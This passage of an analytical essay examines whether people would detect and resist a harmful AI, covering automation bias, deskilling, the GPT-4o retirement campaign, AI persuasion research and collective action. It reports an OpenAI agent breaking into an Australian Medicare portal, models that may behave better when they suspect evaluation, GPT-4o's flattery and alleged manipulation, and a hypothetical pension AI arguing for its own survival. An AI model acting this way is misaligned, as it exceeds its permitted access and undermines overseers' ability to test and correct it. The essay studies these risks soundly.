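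*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali et al., 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust its recommendation. The rating and the light were based on the average verdict of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light could show physicians which cases to doubt, which a course cannot do. But because the warnings came from other AIs, the method protects people only from faults that those AIs can detect and do not share.

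Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested simpler messages. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI helped with the first 60 samples but made systematic mistakes, and the students then classified 25 more on their own. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less than students told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also helped. In the third, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

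The students also tended to repeat the AI's bias when they classified samples without its help, though warnings reduced this. If the same happens at work, a biased system gradually damages the independent judgement people need to recognise its bias. A pension manager who learned the trade alongside the AI, for example, may have no standard for a good investment other than the AI's.

Military training may do more. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft and could change their answer after receiving advice. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about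 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to whether a system had been extensively tested. But they differed from the public in other ways and took the survey three years later, so their training may not explain the results.

### Why people also reject good advice

In the same experiment, both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. This measure is crude because it also counts people who were confident in their first answer, but the result fits many earlier studies of people who trust machines too little.

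The best-known work is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies with 2,367 participants in total, people forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same things. The model was compared with a human, who in most of the studies was the participant. Participants first saw how well the model did, how well the human did, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

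People's average error was larger than the model's in every study, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both the model and the human perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference could have been chance. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced participants' confidence in it, while seeing the human's larger mistakes mostly left their confidence in the human unchanged.

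People abandoned the model soon after it erred, which seems to suggest that they would push back. However, participants who watched the model learned the true answer after every forecast, so they could see each mistake and how large it was. The pension savers will not learn the true answer until they retire. The participants were also wrong to abandon the model, because they reacted to its errors without giving enough weight to how it compared with the alternative.

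Later research found a weaker and less consistent aversion. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. It varied with the type of AI and the subject, was changing quickly, and often depended on how researchers had set up the study. Another meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. A company could therefore keep uneasy customers by letting them adjust a system's output, whether or not the adjustments fixed the problem.

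Professionals sometimes reject good advice as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. A deadly case outside medicine occurred in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

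### When over-trust or rejection is more likely

These findings are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. People are more likely to over-trust a system when it has a good record, its output is hard to check, and nobody finds out the right answer afterwards. Those who are new to the work are also more likely to over-trust it. People are more likely to reject a system when they see an obvious mistake, are experts, or have already formed their own view. The West Point cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which may partly explain why they changed it so rarely.

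General suspicion of AI is much less useful than being able to tell good output from bad. In the art task from *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, people who did better on questions where the AI misled them tended to do worse on questions where it was right. Some of their apparent vigilance was probably just reluctance to take the AI's advice.

People tend to over-trust systems whose everyday output is good and whose faults are hard to see, like those in the slow scenarios. A watchdog's false alarms, however, are visible mistakes. If people treated the factory AI and its watchdog as Dietvorst's participants treated the model, they would abandon the watchdog after its first few dozen false alarms and keep the factory AI, whose faults they cannot see.

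People might detect a fault together that they cannot detect alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. With the richest interface tested, participants overrode wrong advice in 35% of cases and correct advice in 23%. A single override is therefore very weak evidence that the AI was wrong. Over 1,000 decisions, however, there would be about 350 overrides if the advice were always wrong and about 230 if it were always correct, which is a clear difference.

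A realistic decline would be harder to spot. If the AI's error rate rose from 5% to 15%, overrides at those rates would rise only from about 23.2% to 24.5%. Reliably distinguishing that increase from chance would take roughly 10,000 decisions. A large company makes that many quickly, but it also owns the records, so it can decide whether anyone counts the overrides and whether outsiders learn the result.

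### How outsiders find out

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened after the break-in.

OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get into another health agency's data and turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for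 Medicare, at an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

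The government began investigating only because OpenAI had searched its own records and disclosed what it found. Without that search, Australians might still not know. The agency also lost time after the email arrived, so faster disclosure by companies would help only if someone at the receiving agency was ready to read it.

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most from May or June. This is much more than outsiders could have discovered, and it suggests that companies don't always hide such cases. But the number depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched and what it chose to publish, as well as on how often its agents misbehaved. A company that searched less would publish fewer cases and look safer. Independent testing can only partly make up for this, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave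 better than usual. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A company can find a break-in in its logs months later and report it, but the pension firm may have no definite event to report. Each trade could be legal and each statement could add up correctly, so a law requiring companies to report incidents would not cover the slow loss. Someone outside the firm would need the trading data to reveal it, and enough expertise to estimate what the savers will be able to buy when they retire.

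## Why people may not want the system stopped

Suppose an outside economist obtains the pension firm's trading data and proves that savers will be able to buy less in retirement than their statements suggest. Many savers would want the AI switched off. Others might accept the findings and still want to keep the AI, because they benefit from it, can't easily manage without it or have grown attached to it. The AI or its owners might also have persuaded them that the loss is small or worth accepting.

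It is easy to find individuals with each of these motives. But a motive can explain why a whole society tolerates a harmful system only if it affects a large share of the public, or the people who decide whether to stop the system, and outweighs their reasons to object.

### When most people gain

Material benefit doesn't explain much in the original pension case, because savers who learn the truth find out they weren't benefiting. People who know a system is harmful have a material reason to keep it only if they really do benefit, which usually means that the harm falls on someone else.

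Suppose instead that the AI makes most savers better off at the expense of those who change jobs often. Of every 100 savers, 95 gain £1,000 each and 5 lose £30,000 each.

Total gain: 95 × £1,000 = £95,000

Total loss: 5 × £30,000 = £150,000

The savers as a group are £55,000 worse off, but once they know who the losers are, 95% of them have a financial reason to keep the AI and stay quiet. If they learn about the scheme before anyone can tell who will lose, each saver faces an average loss of £550 and has a reason to object.

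Gains from a system weaken resistance across a society only if the winners are confident that they will keep winning. A saver with a steady job might lose it next year, or have a daughter who changes jobs often. The winners must also believe that repairing the system would cost them most of their gains. If the firm could stop harming the minority and still pay everyone else £900, few savers would have much reason to defend the original version. A majority is therefore most likely to stay silent when the harm falls on people they rarely meet, such as workers abroad, and when no cheap repair exists. Even then, each loser has 30 times as much at stake as each winner, so the larger side will not necessarily fight harder.

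### Skills that fade with disuse

People who depend on an AI may lose more by giving it up than they gained by adopting it. Suppose a hospital's doctors find growths in 30% of patients before they get an AI and in 35% with its help. After several years of using it, they find growths in only 25% of patients without it. Turning the AI off would then lower the detection rate by 10 percentage points, although adopting it raised the rate by only 5. Patients who knew that the AI had a serious fault might still prefer it to an unaided doctor.

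The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. The study compared only colonoscopies done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

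The study was not randomized, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. A seasonal pattern or other trend could also explain part of the fall. The review found no other study that directly measured skill loss from medical AI.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (June 2026), is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

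| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between doctors, the researchers found no clear change from the first phase to the last in either group. The less experienced doctors' unadjusted rate was better after the software was removed than at the start, mostly because the doctors with the lowest rates did few procedures in the last phase. For both groups, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate, but not a smaller one. The two studies also counted different growths.

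The trial has weaknesses too. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The group was also about 17 months further into the trial by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months with the software harms a trained doctor's skills, but they suggest that any harm is modest.

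Neither study tested the situation that matters most for a slow scenario, in which people have never learned to do the work without AI. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and the experienced ones had performed more than 1,000. For them, working without the software meant returning to something they already knew how to do.

Lost skills would weaken resistance across a society only if most workplaces lost them during the same period and schools and employers stopped teaching them. Retraining would also have to take longer than the public would tolerate poor service. A country that kept a few hospitals or pension managers working without AI could use them to train the rest. Keeping them costs money every year and seems useless until something goes wrong, so competing firms have little reason to do it.

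Dependence can also make people more demanding, because someone who can't do without a faulty system has a strong interest in getting it repaired. Dependence mainly reduces support for switching the system off, so it matters most when nobody can repair the fault while the system is running. Whether dependent people could force a change if they wanted one is a separate question.

### Do people defend what they depend on?

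People who depend on a system have more to lose by objecting to it, and one theory in social psychology predicts that they may also be more inclined to defend it. System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people have a psychological need to see the social arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate. According to a summary by Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2016), who are critics of the theory, this need can work against people's own interests and is strongest among those whom the system treats worst. Applied to pensions, the theory predicts that some savers with the smallest pensions and no other provider would defend the firm more strongly than wealthy savers would.

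The critics accept that disadvantaged people sometimes defend a system that harms them, but doubt that they have a special motive to do so. *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* describes the evidence for such a motive as mixed. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues argue that people's ordinary needs to see society accurately and to feel good about their own group are enough to explain the behaviour. On this account, a saver who calls the firm legitimate may just be reporting that most people treat it as legitimate and that it isn't about to change.

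In a rebuttal to Rubin, Owuamalam, Spears and Caricati (2023), defenders of the theory call the critics' account fatalistic because it implies that protest by disadvantaged people is unrealistic. They also say the account assumes that people see the system as legitimate, when it should explain why they do.

The dispute bears on whether proof of harm would lead to pushback. If people have a separate need to defend the system, such proof could make some of them defend it harder. If the critics are right, support should fall once savers learn that the firm is cheating them and see that change is possible. The motive could hold back a whole society only if it were strong in most people and persisted after a realistic alternative appeared. The research began with the study of social hierarchies, and since the evidence is disputed even there, it is a weak basis for predicting how people will treat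 AI.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Many users loved its warm, informal manner, but that manner also caused trouble. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model flatter users excessively, and families began suing the company that August. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (QbitAI 量子位, 2026), seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

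On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the following week. In about 27% of the posts, users described a personal attachment to the model, and in 13% they said their work depended on it. Some posts did both. One user told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many users were angry that the company had given them no choice.

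Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In late September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o, and the campaigners protested again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

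Even that small share could be a lot of people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.1% of them chose GPT-4o, that would be about 800,000 people. Campaigners argued that the percentage was misleadingly low, because free users could not select the model and ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5.

Far fewer people campaigned. The main petition, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. A petition asking OpenAI to release the model for non-commercial research had 472, and just over 30 people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, so a fairly small group was posting often, at almost ten posts per account. QbitAI recounts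 that the campaigners' demands shrank over time. They first wanted the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and finally asked it at least not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded to these later requests.

Attachment therefore helped delay the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. Some people see even the delay as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's concern that a model built to be emotionally responsive can influence its users to oppose its withdrawal. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts under the name roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

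The GPT-4o campaign was easy for OpenAI to handle in one respect, because the company wanted to retire the model and could do so whenever it liked. A regulator that ordered a company to withdraw a profitable companion AI would face both the company, with its money and lawyers, and the attached users, who could attract public sympathy. We can't tell from the GPT-4o case who would win.

Attachment would weaken resistance across a society only if many more people felt it strongly, and felt it towards the system doing the harm. People are unlikely to become attached to a trading algorithm, but an AI that manages someone's pension and is also their closest confidant would be harder to switch off. Companies can also reduce opposition to withdrawing a model by making the withdrawal feel less final. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every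 model it has released for as long as the company exists.

Campaigns like this can also involve little emotion. After OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes, users started *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition that stresses work, education and accessibility.

### How far AI can talk people round

Two sets of large experiments in 2025 measured how much a short conversation with an AI changes people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again.

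The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a written message from the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to the AI's persuasiveness, although many people fear that AI will persuade by working out each person's weaknesses. Giving people a lot of information worked best. When told to do this, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Training a model to be persuasive also helped, and could make a small, free model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims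 less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's minds about real elections. Their experiments involved 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to Nature Asia (2025), and more than 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before elections in 2025. Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effect in Canada was nearly three times as large, but fell by more than half when the model could not cite facts and data. Scientific American reported that the largest shift came in a smaller experiment, with 500 people, about a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to an online summary of the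 paper.

Some people also changed how they said they would vote. In the United States, support for Harris rose by about 2 percentage points among people who talked to the model that favoured her, and support for Trump rose by about 1.4 points among those who talked to the model that favoured him. In Canada, talking to the model that favoured Mark Carney raised support for him by about 5 points.

These effects could decide a close vote, but they would rarely turn a firm opponent into a supporter. Suppose a saver rates her support for switching off the pension AI at 80 out of 100. If a conversation lowers her rating by 10 points and 40% of the effect lasts, she will be at 70 right afterwards and 76 a month later, so she would still want it switched off. The experiments tested only one or two conversations, but people who use an AI every day might have hundreds. Nobody knows whether the effects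 would add up, level off or provoke resistance.

What people say may also be a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 people in which AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It reports no sign that the AI's effects on attitudes matched its effects on behaviour. Either side could use these methods, including critics of the pension firm who want people to sign a petition against it.

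For persuasion to weaken resistance across a society, owners would need much better access to the public than their critics have, and people would have to keep listening even though they knew who was speaking. The evidence on whether people would keep listening is mixed. The AI in the election experiments shifted participants' views even though they knew it would try to persuade them. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against common economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A pension AI that argued for its own survival would have an obvious interest in the outcome, which might make savers more suspicious. None of these experiments tested an AI arguing for its own survival.

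### Conversations that people ask for

An AI can also distort people's judgement when no one is trying to persuade them. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judge or act against their own values. Since they could rarely tell what a person's values were from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for attachment and dependence, which made disempowerment more likely.

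| Severe pattern | What it looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
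| Dependence | The user says they can't get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each of the first three patterns. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

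The researchers also found signs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. This is a loose test, because the scale has only four steps.

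Users who left feedback gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They did so less often than usual when they seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. But according to Anthropic's summary, people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to approve. Regret can therefore lead people to correct some of these problems, but not false beliefs they still hold.

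The share of worrying conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but a change in who leaves feedback could alone explain it. Even if the rise is real, severe distortion would have to become hundreds of times more common before it affected a large part of everyday use. Mild distortion could more plausibly affect a whole society if it pushed millions of people in the same direction, for example by reassuring all of them that AI-run pensions are safe, but the study did not test for this.

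### Heavy users who still want limits

In opinion polls, many people say they use AI regularly and also want governments to restrict it. This suggests that benefiting from AI and depending on it do not reliably lead people to defend it.

People can use AI and still want it restricted, because one person's decision to stop using it leaves everyone else's use unchanged, while a restriction applies to everyone. A pension saver can keep her money in the firm with the highest returns and vote for a law that would force every firm to trade more cautiously, just as a driver can drive at the current speed limit and support a lower one. Rising use of AI is therefore poor evidence that the public is content with it.

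On the other hand, people can easily support restrictions in general while their own favourite service is safe, and the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o faced losing theirs. Among the posts in Wu's study that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, but in 29% users said that OpenAI had violated users' rights or acted unfairly. This second group wanted to keep the model and also wanted tighter limits on the company.

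People in this position are likely to support repairs and resist a shutdown. Savers who depend on the pension firm could back a law that made it publish what their balances will buy in retirement. But they might fight an order for the firm to stop trading for six months while inspectors worked out what the AI was doing. If repairs are enough, their dependence does little damage and may even add to the pressure for reform. In a case like Christiano's second story, where the repairs hide the worst problem, the same people could push hard for more repairs and oppose the shutdown that would work.

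## From private objection to organised opposition

Suppose a million savers have read the economist's findings and want the pension firm to change its AI. Each of them stands to lose £2,000 over their retirement, or £2 billion between them. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson explained why such a group often does nothing, even when every member agrees about what should happen. If a campaign succeeds, the savers who took no part will get their £2,000 too. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each person does better by leaving it to others.

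### Why a large group may do nothing

A simple rule captures the problem. A person acts if

p × B + S > C

where p is how much their taking part raises the chance of success, B is what success is worth to them, S is any satisfaction they get from taking part, and C is the cost in time, money and risk. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term like S in 1968 to explain why people bother to vote.

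Say that joining the savers' campaign takes an evening, worth £20, and that each person who joins raises the chance of success by one in a million. If they all join, success is certain. One saver's expected gain from joining is

0.000001 × £2,000 = £0.002

or a fifth of a penny, in return for £20. Unless they enjoy campaigning or feel they ought to do it, nobody joins, although each of them would come out £1,980 ahead if they all did.

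The sum looks very different when the harm is local. Data centres are buildings full of computers, and AI companies need them to train and run their models. If a new one would take £40,000 off the value of each of 200 nearby homes, and each household that goes to the council meeting raises the chance of stopping it by a quarter of a percentage point, the expected gain from going is

0.0025 × £40,000 = £100

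which is five times the cost of the evening. The homeowners stand to lose £8 million in total, a tiny fraction of the savers' £2 billion, yet they have far more reason to turn up.

Small groups with large stakes can also act without much cooperation. If ten employers that had guaranteed their workers' pensions each faced a £20 million loss, one might pay £1 million for a lawsuit with a 10% chance of success, even if the other nine contributed nothing. Large stakes also help the other side, since an AI company with billions to lose has a much stronger reason to spend money on politics than any single voter.

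Olson thought large groups mostly act through organisations that can make people pay or offer them something else they want. A savers' association could charge £10 a year for pension advice and set aside half for campaigns. With 100,000 members, it would have £500,000 a year for lawyers and actuaries, even if every member joined only for the advice.

People sign petitions and go on marches much more often than the rule predicts without S. Including S fixes this but makes the theory hard to disprove, because enough enjoyment could explain any turnout. The rule is more useful for comparing cases. It predicts that people will organise more readily against a harm that is large for each of them, close to home and under the control of a few officials than against one spread thinly across a country.

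### How one person can decide whether a crowd forms

People also watch what others do before deciding whether to act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must be acting before that person joins in.

In a group of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number, the person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting alone. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until everyone has joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still protest, but nobody would join.

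The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a pollster who interviewed both crowds would find them almost identical. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker.

This example is unusually fragile because it has exactly one person at each step. But Granovetter also found sudden jumps in more realistic crowds. In another example, the thresholds of 100 people followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people acted when the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds varied, was just under 12.2, but nearly everybody did when it was slightly higher. More variation means more people with very low thresholds, and they get the others started.

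An organiser can have the same effect. If one paid campaigner with a threshold of 0 joins the crowd that failed, two people are acting. That brings in the two people with thresholds of 2, and then everybody else. A campaign group with a small staff may therefore matter more than its size suggests, as long as many people are already close to joining.

### Opinions that people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He called it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to misstate their views in public. In his account, people weigh the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for honesty. The penalty shrinks as more people speak up, so each person has a point at which they stop pretending. Kuran cited a survey in which only 5% of East Germans said that, a year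 before the peaceful revolution, they had expected it.

The pension firm's analysts could be in this position. If all 100 privately distrust the AI, but each will say so only after ten colleagues have, nobody speaks and the directors see a confident team. If ten analysts then resign together and publish their reasons, the other 90 could speak out within a week, even though no one has changed their mind about the AI.

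People are often wrong about what others think. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, of whom 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. On average, people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. In an experiment published in 2020, 32% of the men who learned the true figure signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who did not.

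But learning that you have allies can also make you less likely to act. Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students in Hong Kong how many of their classmates planned to attend a protest in 2016. Students who learned that more people were going than they had expected became less likely to go themselves. Olson would have predicted this, since each extra protester makes the next one less necessary. Granovetter's model predicts the opposite. Having company may matter more when protesters fear punishment or ridicule than when protesting mainly takes up an afternoon.

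These studies do not show whether people underestimate opposition to AI, but some evidence suggests that people expect such opposition to fail. In a US survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in its development until it is proven safe. Yet a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. Under Olson's rule, p is close to zero for people who think the outcome is settled, however strongly they object.

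### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. The four polls in the table come from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports an AP-NORC survey; Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); the University of Southern California's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026); and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

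| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, adults nationwide | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
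| University of Southern California | October 2026, 2,980 Americans | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% say too little |
| Navigator Research | Early October 2026, national sample | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

Negative opinion is common in both parties and among frequent AI users. In the University of Southern California survey, 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day said the government was doing too little. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered them in June.

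Support for a complete stop depends heavily on how the question is worded. Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of over 1,300 likely voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until there are rules for it and to ban superintelligence. But when Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. When the only options are a pause or no pause, many people who would prefer a slowdown probably choose the pause.

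People also disagree about who should take charge. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI development, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well. When people in the Navigator Research poll could choose up to three options from a list, 48% picked independent experts and 33% picked a new federal agency. Politicians therefore have a large audience for complaints about AI but much less guidance about what to do.

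### How much people care

A person can favour regulation in a survey without considering it a priority. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that matter most for the president and Congress. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August, then rose to 21% in October, after a summer that included the Hugging Face break-in. That was about as many as chose crime or taxes, but far fewer than the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living.

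The people with the strongest feelings about AI are mostly critics. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Strong feelings motivate people to turn out, so a company that wants supporters at a public meeting has few enthusiasts to call on.

General worry about AI has hardly changed in three years. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who said they were more concerned was 52% in summer 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, opposition to data centres grew from a few local disputes into a national movement.

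Opinion about data centres has changed a great deal, so the growing opposition does not seem to be one of Kuran's sudden movements, in which people start to act on opinions they have long held. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 32% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community in December 2025 and 58% did in September 2026. Strong opposition rose from 17% to 36%. Americans also don't seem afraid to criticise AI in public. Preference falsification is more likely inside AI companies and firms that depend on AI, where people could lose their jobs for giving an honest opinion. A simpler explanation for the wider public's opposition, based on Olson's rule, is that companies began building next to people's homes.

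### Where people have organised

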